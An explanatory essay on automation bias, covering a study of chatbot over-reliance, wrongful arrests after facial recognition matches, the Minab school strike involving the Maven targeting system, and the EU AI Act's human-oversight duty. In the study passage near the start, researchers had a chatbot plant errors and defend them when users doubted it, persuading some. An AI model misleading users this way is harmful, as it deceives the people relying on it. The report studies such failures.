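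The participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city. In the article task, one error replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a description of what a sneeze flushes out. For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. For the survival task, they compared people's rankings with and without the chatbot.

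They found five patterns:

- In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit them. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the text afterwards.
- People who relied on it less often began by reading the task or the article. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
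- In the survival task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked. The others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
- When summarising the article, heavy reliers scrolled quickly to an obvious place and moved a large block of text. The others went to particular words and changed them.
- Some heavy reliers paused, seemed to doubt the answer, and then asked the chatbot about it.

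The last pattern resembles Schwartz's question about *Varghese*. One participant wrote that he had explained his disagreement to the chatbot "and it convinced me". Another asked it about the lack of air on the moon. These people had noticed that something might be wrong, which is usually the hard part, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error. The researchers had told it to defend its mistakes. A more sycophantic chatbot might have agreed with them and corrected the error.

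The article summary was the easiest task to check because the original was on the screen. Reading 700 words takes about three minutes at a normal speed, which leaves 12 minutes for the summary. But some people who relied heavily on the chatbot reported giving it the whole article and only glancing over the result.

Liu and colleagues found correlations between behaviour and over-reliance, and tested them by checking whether patterns found in one part of their data also held in another. Some rest on very few people; the pattern of pausing and then asking the chatbot, for example, came from nine participants. The link with copying is also partly built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and leaves it unchanged has kept the error, whatever they were thinking.

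Liu and colleagues' explanations are more speculative. They interpret frequent copying as fast, intuitive thinking and careful editing as slower, analytical thinking, based on psychological theory and what people later wrote about their strategies. They acknowledge that they did not directly measure what anyone was thinking.

The time limit could also explain some of the behaviour. The researchers chose tasks that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish in 15 minutes, and told them to use it. Participants who pasted a paragraph unread may have done so to finish on time rather than because they trusted it. Everyone had the same limit, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have checked more if given an hour.

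Liu and colleagues propose that software could respond to these patterns as they happen. For instance, if someone keeps pasting chatbot text, the software could highlight the names and numbers and look for sources that confirm them. They have not tested this. Such a check might have caught the fake citations in *Mata*, but it would not help with a summary like the one of the tablet review, where each fact is correct and the problem is what is missing.

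## Arrests based on facial recognition matches

When facial recognition software suggests a match for a man on a bank's security camera, a detective cannot look up whether it is right, as a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. The quickest check is to compare the two faces, but this is weak because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the suspect. Stronger checks, such as finding out where the candidate was on the day of the crime, may take only a phone call or a request for records, but police in several American cases arrested an innocent person without doing them.

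### What a face search returns

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing police over his arrest in 2024. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers explain how a face search works. An officer uploads a picture of the unknown person (the probe image). The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the code of every photograph in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the most similar faces, which may include dozens or even hundreds of people.

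At most one person on the list is the offender, and he may be far from the top. If the database has no photograph of him, everyone on the list is innocent, but the software still ranks someone first. A police force could set a minimum score for a match, but a close enough lookalike would still pass.

A score of 93% describes how close two codes are on that system's own scale, but it is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person.

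A poor probe image also makes it harder to distinguish the offender from people who look like him, because it shows less detail. Databases consist largely of mugshots and driving-licence photographs, in which people face the camera in good light. Probe images often come from surveillance cameras, which may catch a blurred or shadowed face from an angle.

### Why a low false-match rate still produces false candidates

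Florida's police use a database called FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly matched photographs of different people once in every million comparisons, a search of the whole database would produce about 38 false candidates. The same error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares a face only with its owner's.

| False matches per comparison | Average false candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
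|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.9 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 32% |

These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every image shows a different person and every comparison is independent. But the same person may appear several times, and a blurred probe image could match far more people than a sharp one. A larger database also makes false candidates more convincing, because the best lookalike among 38 million faces will usually be closer than the best among 38,000.

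Ranking the candidates helps only when the offender is in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, the offender is in the database in 60 of them, and the software ranks him first in 54 of those. The software has ranked the offender first in 90% of the searches where it could, but the person at the top of the list is still innocent in 46 of the 100 searches.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police used facial recognition to identify the suspect as Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived over 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. She says she had never been to North Dakota, according to CNN reporter Sottile.

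Accounts differ on which picture led police to her. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* cites charging documents in which police identified her as the suspect in surveillance videos. NewsTalk 98.7 reports that Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said police in neighbouring West Fargo had submitted the photograph from a fake ID. The difference matters because a fake ID may not show the person using it. If this one showed someone else, the software could have matched the photograph correctly and still led police to an innocent person.

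A detective compared the match with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. Police then obtained a warrant. Lipps says in WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Police did not interview her in any depth until 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the case against her ended on 24 December.

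Most of those records must have existed before police asked for the warrant. Detectives sometimes avoid questioning a suspect early because it could warn a guilty person, but they could have sought her bank records without speaking to her.

The check was clearly worth making. Lipps spent 163 days in jail, so even if a detective thought there was only a 5% chance that the match was wrong, a reliable check would prevent about eight days of wrongful jail time on average. It might take the detective a few hours, but someone else would go to jail if the match was wrong.

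Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards, and admitted only "a few errors". On 24 March 2026, police chief Zibolski apologised and announced new limits on facial recognition (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He had learned the week before that the match came from another department's AI software rather than a state database.

Automation bias may explain why police settled on Lipps as their suspect, but not why she waited five months for a proper interview. Anybody named in a mistaken warrant could have faced the same delay.

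### A father in Jacksonville

In September 2026 the Florida Trib, a news organisation, published *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), an investigation into the arrest of a 38-year-old Jacksonville man it calls Nick. A sheriff's deputy had arrested him after an online sting, on charges of soliciting a child and unlawfully using a communication device, but he had committed neither crime. According to Payne, the arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to order his separation from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case.

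Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the deputy relied on AI to reach a conclusion instead of fully investigating. The alleged crime took place online, and a resemblance between two faces does not connect a man to a particular phone or account. Police could have checked for that connection before they arrested him.

The deputy declined to discuss the case. Prosecutors left her off their "Brady List" of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. Their spokesman said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. Webster-Bass also writes that the deputy did not act dishonestly. Leaving out mistakes is reasonable for a list about honesty, but it means the list does little to encourage officers to check a match.

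### Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused and he left. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on a lawsuit by Osorio, a man who lived in Nebraska. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Osorio and the Facebook profile of another man.

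Kilmer had reason to doubt the search result because the software had suggested two people for one suspect, so at least one of them was innocent. The lawsuit does not explain why he concluded that the suspect was Osorio. According to the lawsuit, the two men had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and Kilmer did not investigate further.

Osorio's home in Nebraska was only weak evidence in his favour, since people who pass fake cheques can travel. His whereabouts on the day of the attempted fraud were much stronger evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer knew from the start when and where the attempted fraud happened, so before seeking Osorio's arrest he could have asked where Osorio was at the time. Kilmer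 denies wrongdoing.

### Officers who know that a match is only a lead

According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police department's policy did not allow a match to establish somebody's identity. The police in Jacksonville Beach, who obtained the warrant for Dillon's arrest, had a similar rule that search results were "strictly investigative leads". But Dillon's lawyers point out that this policy did not cover how to judge the quality of a probe image, or what other evidence officers needed before asking for a warrant.

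An officer may also know the rule and not apply it. Jason Killinger is suing over his 2023 arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to his complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified that a match needs corroboration and that there was none in Killinger's case. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had also known that one message was not enough reason to do so.

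### How a match contaminates a line-up

Police often follow a match by showing a witness a set of photographs. In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in November 2023. A search using grainy footage from the restaurant put Dillon on a list of possible matches. Police then showed a witness a set of photographs that included Dillon's, and the witness picked him. His lawyers say this witness had not seen the crime.

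If the software has matched an innocent person who looks like the offender, a line-up is unfair to him. Police fill the other places with people who resemble him, so he will usually look most like the person the witness remembers. A witness who picks him seems to confirm the match independently, but is responding to the same resemblance that produced the software's match. The witness may be reporting a real likeness, unlike the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

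Suppose police hold a line-up after each of the 100 searches in the earlier example, where the top candidate was guilty in 54 and innocent in 46. If witnesses pick the offender 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, they will pick 43 guilty people and 28 innocent ones. A person they pick is guilty 61% of the time, up from 54% before the line-up. If police had found the innocent suspects in a way unrelated to their faces, witnesses might pick only 10% of them, or about five people, and a pick would be right 90% of the time.

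A line-up can therefore be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how police found the suspect. If they found the suspect through a facial recognition match, an officer who treats the line-up as strong evidence will count the same resemblance twice.

Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, had a different complaint about his line-up. Atlanta Black Star reports that police in Jacksonville were looking for a man who had used a fake Georgia ID to sell a stolen car for $30,000 in a supermarket car park. In the San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*, Richardson says the victim picked him from a group of men who looked nothing like him. If so, he would have stood out. His lawyer later produced timesheets showing that he was at work in North Carolina at the time of the sale. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped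 the charges in May 2026.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls facial recognition "one tool among many" and cites line-ups and witness identifications as further confirmation, according to Gadget Review's *Are AI Arrests Becoming An Epidemic?*. That defence is convincing only if the other evidence does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

Dillon's lawyers say police had such evidence and left it out of their warrant application. A search of licence-plate readers had indicated that his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. This is fairly weak evidence, because a driver can miss the cameras or travel in someone else's car. The distance was harder to explain, because Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant and the suspect was reportedly a regular customer there.

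### How software affects people's own comparison of faces

In the face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, people often dropped their own answer when a simulated facial recognition system gave a different one. This made them more accurate, because the system was usually right. A detective who compares the photographs himself may likewise be influenced by the system's match, even if he feels that his check is independent.

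Detectives are in a more difficult position than the participants, who answered before they saw the system's verdict and so knew when they disagreed with it. A detective generally sees a candidate's face only because the software selected it, so he has no earlier opinion to compare with the match. The participants also had good reason to trust their system. A detective may give the same weight to the top name from a search of millions, which may be wrong far more often.

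Even professional facial examiners make errors about 30% of the time on average in simulated face-search tasks, according to a figure cited by Dillon's lawyers. A colleague who compared the pictures without knowing which candidate the software ranked highest would avoid its influence, but could still mistake a close lookalike for the suspect.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had also argued for qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right, on the grounds that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Meredith refused to grant it for now.

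The case is at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Nobody has yet proved in court that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he can still dispute it. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but one district judge's ruling does not bind them.

The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. An officer who adds a line-up to a match could argue that the line-up corroborates it, even though the witness may have repeated the software's mistake. Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests, more than half of which involved a line-up of this kind. Detroit and Indiana have prohibited arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

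Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who approves a warrant is meant to provide a second check, but usually knows only what the officer chooses to include. Investigators can reduce a list of candidates to a single name before the judge sees it. In a 2015 Jacksonville case, according to Dillon's lawyers, the software assigned low confidence to its match with a man named Willie Allen Lynch. An analyst nevertheless sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and named him as the likely offender. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but could not get enough information about the system to challenge it properly.

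Cleveland police looking for a killer in 2024 later testified that they had received "multiple photos of multiple people" from a facial recognition search, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. They focused on one man, Qeyeon Tolbert, and did not mention the search when they applied for a warrant to enter his home. A trial judge excluded the evidence they found there, and the decision went to appeal.

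### Why police want the leads

The Cleveland case also shows what police hope to gain from facial recognition. They had footage of a possible suspect but no name, and the search led them to a home where they found a gun. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that police believed it was the murder weapon. Whether or not a court admits the gun as evidence, forensic tests can link it to a shooting without relying on its owner's appearance, as a line-up would.

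A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) aims to balance individual privacy with the benefits of facial recognition to public safety. A search can help police even if most of the people it returns are innocent. Suppose each search returns ten people, the offender is among them half the time, and a detective can rule each person in or out in an hour. Police would then identify an offender for every 20 hours of work, on average, in cases where they might otherwise have no suspect. But this works only if the detective spends those hours on evidence other than the face.

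### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

When Robert Williams sued Detroit police in 2021 over his arrest, supporters of the technology called the case an isolated mistake, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Later cases disprove that, but they do not show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests that began with a match, or 0.015% of 100,000. Nobody has published the national total of such arrests, so the rate cannot be calculated.

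The count of 15 is also incomplete. Nick's case became public only in September 2026, after Dillon's lawyers had filed their case. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 took nearly five years to become public. Other cases may never be reported, because defendants cannot report that facial recognition failed if they never learn that police used it.

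The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Lipps had bank records and Richardson had timesheets. An innocent person who spent the day at home alone might never clear his name, and so never be counted. Police could have caught many of the known mistakes easily, but that may be partly because easily disproved mistakes are the ones that become public.

Witnesses and detectives also identify the wrong person without facial recognition, so even a reliable error rate for the technology would not settle whether police should use it. It would be more useful to compare similar investigations with and without a face search. Police forces would then have to record every search, including those that produced no leads, and follow each arrest to its outcome.

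## The strike on the school in Minab

People in a building that a military has wrongly listed as a target get no chance to object, whereas someone arrested after a false match can at least produce timesheets or bank records later. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US records still listed the school as a military site. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets, and officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the software contributed to the mistake.

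### The attack and the number of dead

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The school had been phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. One father was waiting at the entrance when the first missile hit, though he remembered arriving at about 11:20, later than the time the governor gave. His sons, aged seven and eight, died.

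A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had struck the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

Other totals differ, and in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no complete list of the dead. On 11 March, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited Iranian officials for at least 165 dead, and The New York Times (2026) cited them for at least 175. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence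 tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, so 168 is the total in one report and the number of children in another. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because it came from an inquiry months later rather than from announcements in the first days.

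### How a building becomes a target

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, use these entries to set the coordinates for a strike and are supposed to check them. The New York Times reports that if an entry is old, intelligence officers should compare it with newer satellite images. Legal advisers then review the target, and a senior commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target.

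Maven began as a Pentagon project to detect people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir took over. The current system combines sensor data, surveillance and intelligence records on one display. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military planned the attack on Iran. The American version also uses Claude, Anthropic's large language model. According to The New York Times, Claude helps intelligence officers find places of interest but does not directly create targets.

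### Outdated intelligence

The school building was once part of an Iranian naval base less than 100 yards away. By 2016, a wall separated the two. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. People briefed on the military's first findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had nevertheless identified the building to Central Command as a military target.

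In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg found that an analyst noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The military therefore had the right information for almost seven years, but not where the people choosing targets would see it.

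This is the best supported of the reported causes. Two newspapers and Amnesty International examined satellite images and dated the wall to about the same period, and anyone can repeat that work. The images cannot show what was in the military's records, so the reports rely on anonymous officials for that, and the officials' first accounts differed somewhat. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target, and did not know whether the school had been hit by mistake.

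The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three people.

### Ignored warnings

CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

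If this is right, the commanders' mistake was almost the opposite of automation bias, because they dismissed a computer warning they should have heeded. But a warning about an entry's age does not show what has changed at the site. If many entries carried the same warning, it would not have made the school stand out, and acting on it would have meant postponing many strikes. That would explain why commanders ignored the warnings, though it hardly excuses approving targets that nobody had rechecked.

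The evidence consists of anonymous accounts, and nobody has published the warnings themselves. CNN's sources were confident that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

### Cuts to civilian protection

Bloomberg also found that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. According to Erfan, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced the Pentagon staff who did this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Turse (2026) had already reported in July, in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

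The cuts are well documented, but it is harder to know whether a full team would have saved the school. If the team had had four 40-hour weeks before the war to check 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent a combined 96 minutes on each, and one person working alone could have spent less than ten minutes. Ten people could realistically have looked at a recent image of every site, and the playground was easy to see. But they would still have needed the authority to remove a target from the list.

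### Over-reliance on Maven

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the school site among its recommendations for the first day because military records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. This would be an omission error, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

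It is also the least certain of the four causes. The claim is about what staff were thinking, and it comes from a few anonymous people with knowledge of an unpublished review. No public record shows what the staff at Central Command looked at before they accepted the recommendation.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg could draw on six more months of investigation, but people in the military may be more comfortable blaming software than commanders. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, goes beyond Bloomberg's findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

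Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence against the software. Even if Palantir is right, staff may still have relied too heavily on the software. If Maven was never meant to look for outdated intelligence, it could have worked as designed, and anyone who counted on it to do so misunderstood what it was for.

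David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding, but Bloomberg also did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Even if a human made the decision, automation bias could have affected it.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. The inquiry is a 15-6, a type of formal investigation that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026). Members of Congress say the officer in charge submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).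 Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections.

The military also skipped part of its usual review. After a notable strike, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always study all the relevant images and intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this analysis by early July. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it, and that the need to examine failures going back years had caused further delay.

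The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

### What tempo does to review

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school, because teams work in parallel. For example, 50 teams working through the full 24 hours could have spent 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Much of the work also came before the war. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites.

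The average is more informative about the people at the top, because there are fewer of them. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 targets that day, he would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. He would have had to approve them in batches or trust that somebody below him had checked. The military has not made public how it divided the approvals. But three people familiar with its vetting told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have been vetted again.

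Maven reportedly cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Working that fast can remove checks that nobody planned but that happened in the course of the work. An analyst who spends an hour assembling information about a building will probably look at pictures of it and may notice a playground, while one who receives a finished recommendation has to decide to look. Experiments on time limits suggest that people in a hurry correct fewer of an aid's errors, even when they are no more willing to trust it.

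Speed also reduces what a military can learn from its mistakes. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg, and the first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets. If other entries in the database had the same fault, officers would have had to find them while the strikes continued. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

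Checking would have taken little time compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose one in 100 old entries lists a building that is now civilian, and comparing an entry with a recent image takes 20 minutes and reveals four in five of these errors. Finding one such building would take an average of 125 checks, or about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week.

The military argues that delay is dangerous too. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. This is a good reason to hit a mobile missile launcher before it moves, but a weaker one for rushing to strike a building that had stood in the same place for years.

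O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who says the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

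### Approval based on the same record

Cooper said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People often present this as the main safeguard against an AI's mistakes, and human-oversight laws rely on a similar idea. The safeguard can work only if the reviewer has information that reveals the mistake.

Maven recommended the school site because a record described it as military. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against that record would have found the same description and reasonably agreed. A legal adviser who used the record to judge whether the site was a lawful target would have reached the same conclusion.

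Suppose that ten of 1,000 entries describe buildings that have since become civilian. If three people review every target but rely on its entry, all three will miss all ten mistakes. One person who compares each entry with a recent image and spots 80% of the changes would miss two. The extra approvals may even do harm, because a commander who sees that three people agreed has good reason to feel confident unless he knows they all used the same source. Police make a similar mistake when they treat a line-up as independent confirmation of a facial recognition match.

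Reviewers at Central Command had access to satellite images as well as the record, and the school's play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. If CNN's sources are right, the system also warned that the intelligence was old, which should have made the reviewers doubt the record. A human reviewer could have saved the school, but only by looking at something other than the record.

### Central Command's changes since the strike

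Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes new functions that reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence (publicly available information) and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

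This supplies independent evidence only if Maven examines other sources, because rereading the entry that produced the recommendation will repeat the error. If it compares separate databases, it could find a note like the one from 2019, as long as it can access the system where the analyst left it. The most useful addition is probably recent images and open-source information, because a photograph of children on a playground does not depend on what the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote years ago. The software should classify the image before it receives the official label, so that the evidence stays independent.

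Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person updates the entry, the error can return the next time somebody uses it.

Staff may also rely too much on the new checks. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence even before it had these functions, and they now have more reason to expect it. If Maven usually catches such errors, staff may look less carefully at the targets it doesn't flag, as experienced readers of mammograms did when an AI failed to mark a cancer. More warnings will not help if hurried commanders bypass them.

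Central Command could measure this in an exercise. It could put civilian buildings with outdated military labels on a practice target list, then count how many of them Maven flags and how many the staff then remove. It would also need to count how many real military sites the staff remove by mistake. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether the changes have made another strike like the one in Minab much less likely.

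### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting say it protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In principle it could be, since better information about a site should help a military avoid harming civilians there.

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, looked for signs of this in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Shabibi, who wrote the analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

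| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 extra deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes.

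The figures also don't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

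Early versions of Maven's software were also much less accurate than a modern system should be. They correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the developers trained the first models on drone footage from there.

Even accurate detection would not be enough to protect civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in judging who was inside.

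The Somali figures are therefore too weak to show that AI targeting increases civilian harm, but they do not support the claim that it reduces harm either. Safer individual strikes may not mean fewer deaths, because Maven is partly meant to find more targets and speed up strikes on them. If it had cut civilian deaths per strike by 30% while strikes rose from 64 to 153, the number of civilians killed would still have risen by about two-thirds.

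## Legal duties of human oversight and what helps reviewers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that could do serious harm. The Act exempts military systems such as Maven, but it covers many of the aids that hospitals, employers and police forces use. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. Such a law protects people only if overseers catch errors that would otherwise get through, but evidence from cockpits, clinics and police work suggests they often don't.

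### What Article 14 requires

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants or identifying people by their faces (Annex III of the Act). It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do (Annex I).

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* mostly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

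- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The provider has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that overseers catch a particular share of the system's errors. A provider could argue that a clear warning meets this duty.

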